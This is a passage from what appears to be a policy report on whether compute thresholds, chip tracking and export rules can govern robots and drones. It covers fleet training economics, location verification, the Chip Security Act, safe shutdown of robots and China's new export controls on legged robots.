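The figure of 386,000 modules assumes calculations in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. A T5000 peaks at about 2.59 × 10<sup>14</sup> dense BF16 operations a second, and 10<sup>20</sup> divided by that is about 386,000. The same calculation gives about 101,000 H100s. A fleet of 386,000 robots would be roughly twelve times the number Unitree built in 2025, and most of Unitree's robots have much weaker computers than the T5000.

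The 2023 order did not specify a number format. The T5000 is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 97,000 of them would reach the reporting threshold, or 48,000 if a company used the advertised sparse rate. However, the order referred to capacity "for training AI", which suggests using the 16-bit or 8-bit figure.

A much smaller fleet could in theory do a lot of training. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots with T5000s and uses 30 percent of their peak rate:

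$$10{,}000 \times 2.59 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

At that rate the fleet would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in about 149 days. It would match the pretraining compute of GR00T N1 in 25 hours and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about four years. If the robots worked during the day and trained for eight hours a night while they charged, reaching the EU threshold would take about 15 months.

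On paper, training on the fleet is cheap. Running 10,000 modules at 120 watts for 149 days takes about 4.3 million kilowatt-hours, which costs around $640,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting H100s for the same amount of training would cost about $14 million, assuming each one costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. The company has already paid for the robots, so it might consider using them for training at night.

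Memory is the first obstacle. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its gradient and several running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, which only just fits on a T5000. But ordinary training of a model that small is unlikely to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To use that much compute sensibly, the company would need a larger model, which it would have to split across several robots.

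### The cost of communication

The calculation so far assumes that the robots never wait for one another. In ordinary training, each chip processes its own portion of the data, and the chips average their results after each step to keep all copies of the model identical.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit results takes up 14 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. If each robot processes 8,192 tokens per step, a T5000 running at 30 percent of peak computes the step in a little over 4 seconds. The robots would spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting, and the work would take about a hundred years instead of 149 days.

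Developers can avoid most of this waiting by exchanging results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All participants start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each participant calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
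4. The participants exchange these differences, average them and apply the average, so that everyone begins the next round with the same model.

Participants can also exchange much less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the internet in which participants exchanged results once every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 differences, a participant sent only the 64 largest, each rounded to 2 bits. It stored what it left out and added most of that to its differences in the next round, so the information was delayed rather than lost. This cut the data sent in each exchange by a factor of more than 146 compared with sending every difference at 32-bit precision.

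For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same compression would shrink each robot's update from 14 gigabytes to about 0.19. Each robot would train for a little over two minutes, then upload its update in 15 seconds. But in the system that Lidin and colleagues used, every participant also downloads the updates of all the others. At 100 megabits a second, those downloads would take about five minutes a round with 20 robots and 42 hours with 10,000.

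A robot company could avoid this by having a central server average the updates and send each robot one result. Different robots would pick different values to send, so the result would be larger than a single update and the server would have to compress it again. The company could also make the rounds longer, but Lidin and colleagues note that exchanging results less often makes the model worse.

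In Lidin and colleagues' own run, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. They attribute this to connections of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with the compression they report, which implies updates of about 2 gigabytes each. Downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits a second would take over ten minutes. The speeds may apply to each of a participant's eight chips separately, which would make the figures roughly consistent, but a home robot would then have a much slower connection than any of these participants.

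### The largest decentralised training runs

The table lists the largest recent runs whose sizes are public, along with INTELLECT-1 from 2024. The training compute figures use the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 170 |
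| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 35 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 21 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 390 |

Covenant-72B shows that training over the internet can produce a decent model. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the other two decentralised models that Lidin and colleagues tested did far worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Consilience scored 24.2, which is about what random guessing would give on questions with four options.

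Covenant-72B is weak evidence about robots, however, because its participants used data-centre hardware. Each participant's eight B200s, from the NVIDIA generation after the H100, had a combined TPP of about 288,000, roughly that of 70 T5000s. Each participant therefore exceeded MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on its own. The training run linked a handful of powerful servers over the internet, and each server could hold the whole model.

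Pluralis-8B is the better comparison. *Agora* (2026), a paper by the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines trained it over 40 days. Machines could join or leave at any time. Each one held only one part of the model and passed its results to a machine that held the next part. This method removes the memory obstacle, since no robot would need to hold the whole model.

The Pluralis machines completed 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 40 days, a combined average of about 7.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which 19 H100s could match at 40 percent of their peak. If 10,000 robots each contributed as much as the average Pluralis machine, they would need about 17 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, compared with 149 days if communication is ignored. This estimate is rough because the machines were not all connected for the full 40 days, and T5000s may be faster or slower than the mixture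 of cards that people contributed. Nobody has shown that the method works with thirty times as many participants.

A robot fleet would have some advantages over volunteers' computers, because its modules are identical and one company controls their software. Lidin and colleagues had to score participants' updates to filter out copied or low-quality work, which a company could mostly skip with its own robots. But volunteers offer their computers for training, while a robot's owner expects it to be charged and ready in the morning.

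### Will home computers ever train powerful models?

In their 2025 study of security features for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie argue that training very powerful models across many home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". They conclude that governments can focus on data centres and probably exempt consumer graphics cards from international controls.

Researchers who work on decentralised training are more optimistic. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) suggests that progress may be further along than many researchers realise. It cites a 2021 volunteer project that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight data-centre chips. It also cites a public run in 2025 that split a 7.5-billion-parameter model across participants.

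These results don't contradict Aarne and Petrie, because their claim is about models very powerful relative to the state of the art at the time. Home computers can train a model with 8.6 billion parameters, but that model, Pluralis-8B, took less than a three-thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Whatever helps scattered machines train faster usually also helps a company with several data centres, so the gap between them may not close. Aarne and Petrie's claim would look much weaker if someone used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model mostly on consumer hardware.

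Their argument for exempting consumer chips fits robots less well. They expect that anyone trying to buy enough graphics cards for a large cluster would be easy to notice. A robot maker could assemble a cluster without any unusual purchases, because it sells the modules to customers, who pay for the hardware and electricity, and keeps access to them through software updates. Owners might still notice warm robots and higher electricity bills.

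Robot makers currently have little reason to train models across their fleets. Renting H100s to pretrain a robot model such as GR00T N1 would cost around $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Spreading that work over thousands of robots would save less than the salaries of the engineers needed to do it. The training-compute thresholds would also still apply, because they are based on total operations, wherever those take place.

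### Learning from a fleet's data

When a company says its robots learn from one another, it usually means that the robots send recordings to a data centre. The company trains a new model there, using the data centre's compute rather than the robots', and then installs the model on every robot.

Uploading the robots' video requires far less communication than training on the robots. Compressed video at 5 megabits a second adds up to 18 gigabytes over an eight-hour day, which a robot can upload in 24 minutes at 100 megabits a second. One uncompressed exchange of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about as long, but the robot has to upload its video only once a day.

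A fleet's data may be worth much more to the company than its computing power. In two hours, 10,000 robots could record 20,000 hours of data, as much as was used to train LingBot-VLA, although most of it would be repetitive and less useful than demonstrations by a skilled operator. Cluster rules can cover the data centre that processes this data like any other, but they don't measure the advantage the fleet gives its owner.

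Privacy is the best reason to train on the robots themselves. A household might accept a robot that learns in the kitchen but refuse to let video leave the house. The robot could then train a small set of additional parameters and send only those. Such updates can be a few dozen megabytes, so a slow connection would hardly matter. The training would also use far less compute than any threshold.

### Running models on idle machines

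Inference is much easier to spread over a fleet than training. Each request is separate, so the machines don't have to wait for one another, and a request and its answer take up a few kilobytes, compared with the gigabytes that machines exchange in training. The main condition is that the model fits on one machine.

Elon Musk suggested on Tesla's earnings call in October 2025 that the company could pool the computers in its parked cars. If Tesla eventually had 100 million cars, each with a kilowatt of computing hardware, the fleet would total 100 gigawatts, and the cars already have power and cooling. This was an idea for the distant future, not a product, and owners would have to agree to let their batteries be used.

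The idea is technically more plausible than training on the same cars, but each car would run a large model slowly. A T5000 running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would generate fewer than eight tokens a second for a single user. That is acceptable for work that can wait, such as summarising documents overnight.

The US cluster definitions wouldn't cover a fleet like this, because the cars are neither in one place nor connected by a fast network. The November 2026 export rule on remote access wouldn't cover it either, because a parked car is not a data centre. Under MIRI's treaty, the cars would probably count as a single covered cluster, since they would be networked to perform workloads together. The treaty would then require them to be kept in declared facilities, which is impossible for cars that people drive.

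Fleet inference can also contribute to training. Thousands of machines can run a model to generate attempts at a task, and a data centre can then train the model on the best attempts. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating the attempts do much of the computing but don't have to exchange gradients.

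Under the European Commission's guidelines, the operations that generate a developer's non-public training data count towards the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the computing that robots do while recording such data might count too. A robot model with 3 billion parameters that processes about 800 tokens twice a second performs roughly 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Over a year of eight-hour days, one robot would perform about 10<sup>20</sup> operations and a fleet of 10,000 about 10<sup>24</sup>. If the company trained its next model on the recordings and all of these operations counted, a fleet of 100,000 would bring the new model to the threshold in a year, even if the training itself took a hundredth as many operations.

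The Commission probably wouldn't count them, because the robots ran the model to do their jobs and the recordings were a by-product. But the answer is less clear if a company runs robots mainly to produce training data, as some developers do in their own laboratories.

### Adding up TPP

A fleet could also be measured by TPP, the metric used in the export rules. TPP is calculated for a single chip, but officials have also added up the TPP of many chips to describe a whole shipment or a country's imports.

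When exporters apply for a licence for controlled AI hardware, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires them to state the total TPP of each item and provide a purchase order. The bureau generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, so it can routinely calculate how much computing power it is allowing a buyer to import.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further and set quotas for whole countries. Most countries outside a small group of close allies could import a total of about 790 million points of TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million points a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, didn't count towards the quota. In August 2026, before the government formally withdrew the rule, the instructions for licence applicants still mentioned a "per-country TPP allocation".

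Neither system required the chips to be connected, so the method is easy to apply to robots. A quota of 790 million points would equal about 191,000 T5000s. If each of the 31,748 robots that Unitree built in 2025 had contained one T5000, they would have totalled 131 million points. But today's robot modules would not have counted towards the quota, because the data-centre exclusion keeps them out of the controlled category. A government that wanted to include them would have to change the exclusion or write a separate reporting rule.

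Officials would learn less from such a rule than from a similar rule for data centres. A data centre with 131 million points of TPP can train a large model, so the total is a reasonable measure of what its owner could do. For 31,748 robots in different homes and factories, the same total mostly reflects how many robots the company has sold. Officials would learn more by asking whether the company can run its own computations on the robots after the sale, and how fast the robots' connections are.

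## Can chip tracking be extended to devices in the field?

Chip tracking could work for robots that stay in one building with a good internet connection, but it suits drones and household robots poorly. Neither of the two main schemes covers robot modules. NVIDIA's tracking software is for data-centre chips, and the Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, at least in its June text. Tracking also doesn't show what a module is doing. A location check would give the same result whether a drone's module ran a crop-inspection model or a targeting model.

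### How the schemes work

Proposals for tracking chips use four techniques: timing a chip's reply to a known server, having the chip sign a report of its identity, making it renew a licence to keep working, and logging its workload.

The timing method is **location verification** in its best-known form. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

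$$\text{maximum distance} = \frac{\text{signal speed} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away and can't be in China. If the chip is in a robot whose 4G connection adds 40 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,800 kilometres, which includes Beijing. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a slow connection.

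A chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy to report its identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes how the H100 does this. NVIDIA fuses keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) has a valid signature. It can then sign a report that shows an outside verifier that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. Location verification also relies on this proof of identity, since the server has to know which chip it has timed.

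A renewable licence goes further by making the chip need continued permission to work normally. Petrie's design, one of those in Ansari's review, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip until a new signed licence arrives. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1 percent of the transistors on an H100. They would use about 2.4 percent on NVIDIA's much smaller Orin chip, though a chip that size could manage with fewer blocks. A proposal from the research organisation RAND would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

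Workload logs record what a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but NVIDIA built them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a regulator to rely on them. In cooperative data centres, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, partly from power use and network traffic.

The table lists what each scheme requires. In Ansari's ratings, "near-term" means a scheme needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

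| Scheme | Power and connection | Fixed site | Owner's cooperation | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by response time | On, with a fast and steady connection, at each check | Not essential, but makes results much easier to interpret | Installs the software and allows the connection | Near-term in software |
| Signed identity report | On and connected at each check | Not needed | Allows the report | Near-term on existing secure hardware; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
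| Renewable licence | Renewal before each expiry, usually online | Needed only if the licence is tied to a place | Renews the licence, or the chip stops | Requires R&D |
| Workload log | Recording whenever the chip works, and a connection for uploads | Not needed | Hands over complete logs | Requires R&D for tamper-resistant counters |

These ratings are mostly for data-centre accelerators. Ansari warns that security features that work in a data centre may not work in devices used elsewhere.

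### Fleet Intelligence

The most advanced scheme in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software before its release. The customer installs it, and it uses security functions built into the chips to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The company planned to start with Blackwell, then its newest data-centre generation, and was looking for ways to support the previous two. NVIDIA presented the software mainly as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

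NVIDIA gave Fleet Intelligence a second purpose on 30 November 2026, when it said that some foreign cloud providers would have to use it. The company said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's chips, and that export officials can audit the results. CBS News reports that NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

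The figure of 100,000 comes from NVIDIA. It is small compared with the 879,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips that the US government approved for Chinese companies in six months, but it does show that the software runs at a substantial scale. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

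None of this covers NVIDIA's Jetson modules, because the company's announcement was about data-centre chips. Its method of enforcement also wouldn't transfer easily to them. NVIDIA can make tracking a condition of a cloud provider's next order because the provider wants to keep buying its chips, but a farmer who buys one drone from a dealer may never deal with NVIDIA.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

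Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version included the Act by November. On 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the Act had changed very little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it.

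The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. It gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted a product. Commerce could accept non-electronic methods, such as periodic inspections or a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, as well as location checks with a landmark server. The text does not direct Commerce to require off-switches, geographic locks or physical changes to chips.

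The Act covers products under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z codes, along with similar items. It excludes chips, and products that contain them, if they are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The Jetson T5000 and the Orin modules are therefore outside the Act.

The Act's tracking requirement would not cover a faster successor to the T5000 either. In the export rules, the exclusion for non-data-centre chips ends at a TPP of 4,800, but the June text has no such limit. A robot module with a TPP of 5,000 would therefore be a controlled export with no tracking requirement under the Act. The original bill, which U.S. Congress published in May 2025, would have included such a module because it defined the covered products by their export codes. Commerce keeps its other powers under the June text and could still make tracking a condition of a particular export licence.

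The duties on data-centre chips have also become looser. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the main deadline has moved from 180 days in the original bill to a year. Rehman also objects that inspections are "periodic" rather than random, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The March text that Rehman quotes required Commerce to create a duty to report failed checks, but under the June text Commerce only "may" do so.

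### What a Jetson already has

Jetson modules have some of the features a tracking scheme would need. They support secure boot, in which the module checks the signature on its software before starting it. Their processors have a protected area for handling secret keys, and NVIDIA provides tools for updating the modules over a network.

The robot maker largely controls which software runs on its Jetson modules. It creates the signing keys for its own software and permanently burns the matching check into the module. Until then, the module starts software without that check. NVIDIA releases new system software, but the robot maker decides whether and when to install it. NVIDIA therefore can't simply add location verification to every Jetson in the field, which is consistent with its statement that it cannot track products after sale.

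A robot maker that already sends updates could add a location check fairly easily, because its robots contact a server anyway. But a government worried about Chinese robot makers would have to trust them to report on their own products. The protected area may not remove that need for trust. Jetsons base theirs on TrustZone, a security technology from the chip designer Arm, and Ansari cites tests that found continuing design flaws in such systems.

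### A warehouse, a farm and a home

A warehouse robot is the easiest of the three machines to track. It charges every day, stays in one building and belongs to a company with an IT department. If the building has a fast wired connection, a landmark server a few hundred kilometres away could confirm which country the robot is in, even if the warehouse's Wi-Fi adds a few milliseconds of delay. An inspector could also count a hundred robots in an afternoon. The owner might object to workload logs, because a leak would show competitors how busy the warehouse was. The owner might also keep the robots off the internet for security. One computer on the site could then pass on their signed identity reports, though relaying signals through it would make the timing measurements less precise.

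Export officials also have relatively little reason to worry about this customer. A check would still be useful if the company sold its old robots. If a module had responded from Rotterdam for three years and then stopped, investigators would have a starting point.

A farm drone may be out of mobile coverage all day and stored in a shed all winter. It could report its identity whenever it returned to a connected charger, but a rural mobile link would often be too slow to locate it more precisely than to a continent. The drone could instead report its satellite position, which is far more precise, but that position comes from the drone's own software rather than from an independent measurement.

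Licences are a worse fit. If each lasted 30 days, a farm drone stored for five months would need a new one before its first spring flight, perhaps in a field with no signal. A one-year licence would solve that problem, but it would let a diverted module work for up to a year. The control is weakest against weapons, because a strike drone needs its module for only one flight. The Molniya drones that flew without radio signals in Ukraine could not have responded to a server during that flight.

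A household humanoid has mains power and Wi-Fi, so tracking it is technically nearly as easy as in the warehouse. But its owner is a private person, and its location is their home. A check that establishes only the country doesn't need a street address, but it would still reveal the robot's internet address and when it was on to whoever runs the server. Over a few months, those times could show when the family went on holiday. A workload log would be more intrusive because it would record what happens in the household, such as when the robot cooked, cleaned or lifted someone out of bed.

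Supporters of location verification can partly answer these privacy concerns. Foster's proposal covered only country-level location, according to Tom's Hardware, and security specialists told TRT World that such checks need not expose customers' confidential information. The June text also requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data-privacy laws. A monthly country-level check, with the internet address deleted afterwards, would reveal very little, but it would leave a long gap between checks in which a robot could be resold.

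Governments may be harder to reassure than households. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether tracking features could serve as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mechanisms the act would require could weaken chips' security. On a robot, such a weakness could give an intruder access to a machine with cameras and arms. Chinese robot makers also have domestic alternatives to the cheaper Jetsons, so compulsory tracking could lead some to switch.

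### Numbers and costs

The number of robots is not yet a serious obstacle. At its 2025 rate, Unitree would need just over three years to build 100,000 robots, about the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers now. A server can easily handle short messages from that many robots. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is less than $10 for each of 100,000 modules, or at most about 4 percent of the price of a $249 Jetson.

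Following up failed checks would cost much more for robots and drones than for data centres. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 modules, and none of the 1,000 responds to checks. In data centres, perhaps 0.1 percent of the legitimate modules would be offline for a whole month, so about 99 would also fail to respond, and most of the unresponsive modules would be smuggled ones. In robots and drones, 10 percent of the legitimate modules might fail to respond because they are in storage, broken or out of range. That is 9,900 modules, so an investigator would have to go through about ten innocent owners for every diverted module.

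If each enquiry cost $50, following up all 10,900 silent modules every month would cost about $6.5 million a year, or $65 for each of the 100,000 modules. That is about 2 percent of the price of a $3,499 Thor developer kit, but a quarter of the price of the cheapest Jetson. Inspecting scattered devices would cost even more per device. A $1,000 visit to a data centre with 10,000 chips costs 10 cents a chip, but the same visit to a family with one humanoid covers only that robot.

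A regulator could reduce the cost by tracking only the Thor modules, which are expensive and go into fewer machines, but this would miss the Orin modules, the kind that Ukrainian investigators have found in Russian weapons.

### Switching off a moving machine

Shutting down a chip that has lost its licence is more dangerous in a robot than in a data centre, because the robot may be carrying a pan of boiling water or flying over a road. A humanoid that balances on two legs falls over if its balance controller fails. A drone may keep flying if a separate circuit handles its motors, but it loses any navigation and obstacle avoidance that ran on the disabled chip.

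Slowing the chip could be safer than stopping it, depending on which part is slowed and by how much. The robot model π0 takes at least 53 milliseconds per cycle on a Thor. At 1 percent of normal performance, the level in RAND's proposal, each cycle would take more than 5 seconds, so the robot would act on camera images that were seconds old.

A finer method may be possible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) proposes four controls that restrict a GPU's access to its own fast memory. Cutting that access to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80 percent on typical language-model calculations. The same reduction would lengthen π0's cycle to about 265 milliseconds, which might be fast enough for a slow household task. The controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on a GPU.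 Because they act on the GPU, they might not affect a balance controller that runs on the module's ordinary processor cores.

The result comes from a simulation of the A100, an older data-centre GPU, and nobody has built the controls into a chip. A Jetson's memory also works differently, because the GPU and CPU share it. Ma and Forzani mainly address an AI model that misbehaves, and they leave detecting the misbehaviour to others. Their controls settle within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. That speed is an advantage in a data centre, but a robot needs several seconds to put down what it is holding.

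A robot's licence would therefore have to be enforced at a safe moment, for example by blocking new tasks once the robot has returned to its charger. Foster's plans come closer to this than a sudden shutdown would. In 2025 he suggested that chips without a proper licence should not boot. He now intends to introduce a bill next year requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even a check at start-up needs exceptions for uses such as rescue work, where a robot that won't start could lead to a death rather than the loss of a day's crop spraying.

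Remote shutdown also faces a political objection, because whoever can withhold the licences can stop another country's machines. Ansari rates remote shutdown as speculative for this reason. A country with thousands of American-made modules in its delivery vehicles and hospitals would find that power more alarming than the ability to stop a few data centres.

### Which model is it running?

Even a perfect location check can't show a regulator which model is on the module. The software in the Molniya drones recognised propane tanks, and a very similar model could count cattle. The chip would have the same identity and location in both cases.

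Identity reports can also cover software. A module could compute a digital fingerprint of the model file and sign it, and a regulator could compare the fingerprint with a list of approved models. This would work best for a robot with one fixed model, such as a delivery robot. It would be nearly useless for a developer's robot, because even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, and an unknown fingerprint doesn't show whether the new model is dangerous.

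Ansari notes that secure reporting on current GPUs doesn't yet work across many chips at once, which makes it unsuitable for large training runs. A robot usually has only one module, so this limitation wouldn't affect it. But the owner keeps the robot at home or in a workshop and can open it, while few cloud customers can open the servers they use.

Operation counters would add little. They could show that a module was busy for eight hours, and perhaps that it was training a model instead of running one, but fleets of robots are a poor way to train large models. The counters are also years away. For data-centre chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread widely. If work began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

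### The case for tracking anyway

Proponents don't claim tracking will catch every diverted chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to know reliably where the high-end ones are, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them. They consider adding location features through firmware a fairly well-defined technical task, but think enforcing export controls is much harder. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, an approach nuclear inspectors also use.

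They also have a good answer to the claim that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Eight months after the association's objection, NVIDIA made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest option.

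These arguments are persuasive for data centres but weaker for robot modules, because a robot chip that doesn't respond is much less suspicious and someone who needs a few dozen modules for drones can buy them in small lots. A register of sales would probably help more. Each distributor would record a module's serial number and its buyer, and investigators who recovered the module from a weapon could trace it to the last honest seller. Ansari rates chip registers as near-term. A register works for modules that never go online, costs little more than scanning a label, and can't cause a robot to fall. It would not stop the first diversion, and it would depend on resellers in many countries keeping honest records. Still, the GUR's investigators already have modules with legible markings but lack a record of who bought them.

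## What can rules on the robot itself cover that compute rules cannot?

Rules on the robot itself can depend on how fast it runs, where it was built, who supplied its software and whether it has hurt anyone. A chip's processing score and a model's training compute measure none of these. In 2026 the United States closed its market to most new foreign-made mobile robots, and China announced export licences for its more capable legged ones. But most of these rules apply at sale or when a robot crosses a border. They cover later software updates unevenly, and none requires anyone to know how many robots run a given model.

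### China's export controls on legged robots

On 30 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced that exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots from 29 December. The technology site IT之家 reprints the official text in *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). A robot is controlled if it meets any of seven criteria. Robots with wheels on their legs have higher limits for movement.

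| Criterion | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg or more without | The same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | By radio set or satellite | The same |
| Maximum speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
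| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A Reuters report in The Standard, *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, joins three of the criteria with "and", which could suggest that a robot has to meet all of them. The difference matters for Unitree's B2, a large four-legged robot for industrial sites that Unitree says can run at more than 6 metres a second (21.6 km/h) and jump up to 1.6 metres. Either figure is enough to require a licence under the official text. If the rule also required a robot to work in extreme temperatures and carry a radio set, Unitree might have been able to export the B2 without a licence.

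The communication criterion is the hardest to interpret. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), an English-language state media report, translates it as "radio or satellite communication capabilities". If that included Wi-Fi, nearly every modern legged robot would need a licence and the other six criteria would be almost pointless. The Chinese word, 电台, usually means a radio set or station, so the criterion seems to exclude Wi-Fi, but the announcement doesn't define the term.

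The hardware control does not cover Unitree's G1 humanoid, whatever its speed or weight. The announcement excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can combine into a machine that is subject to the control, such as two bipeds that lock together to form a four-legged robot. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the controls as covering bipedal machines, which appears to conflict with this exclusion. UBTech told Bloomberg that the controls would not directly affect its business. The exclusion protects a large trade, since Chinese companies accounted for 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. The ministry says it is concerned about military work such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

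China also controls some robot joints that produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their weight. A joint that barely exceeds the first limit must therefore weigh less than 2 kilograms to exceed the second. The control covers only joints specially designed for a controlled robot, so a powerful joint made only for humanoids doesn't need a licence.

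The software controls are much broader, because they apply to software specially designed for any legged robot, including humanoids. They cover robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that divide work between the robot and remote servers, and systems for collecting data and training models. Another entry covers ten kinds of technology, including motion control, navigation, task decisions and the coordination of several robots, but exempts motion-control technology used for basic research. Unitree could therefore ship a G1 without a hardware licence but need a licence for the software a customer uses to train it. The announcement does not specify whether software already installed on an exported humanoid counts separately.

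This control on robot AI has no compute threshold. A training system specially designed for legged robots needs a licence whether it runs on one gaming card or a thousand H100s. A general system that trains models for robot arms, wheeled robots and legged robots might not need one, because it is not specially designed for legged robots. The announcement does not list trained models by name, although a model that plans a robot's tasks could plausibly count as task-decision technology.

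### Abilities that depend on software

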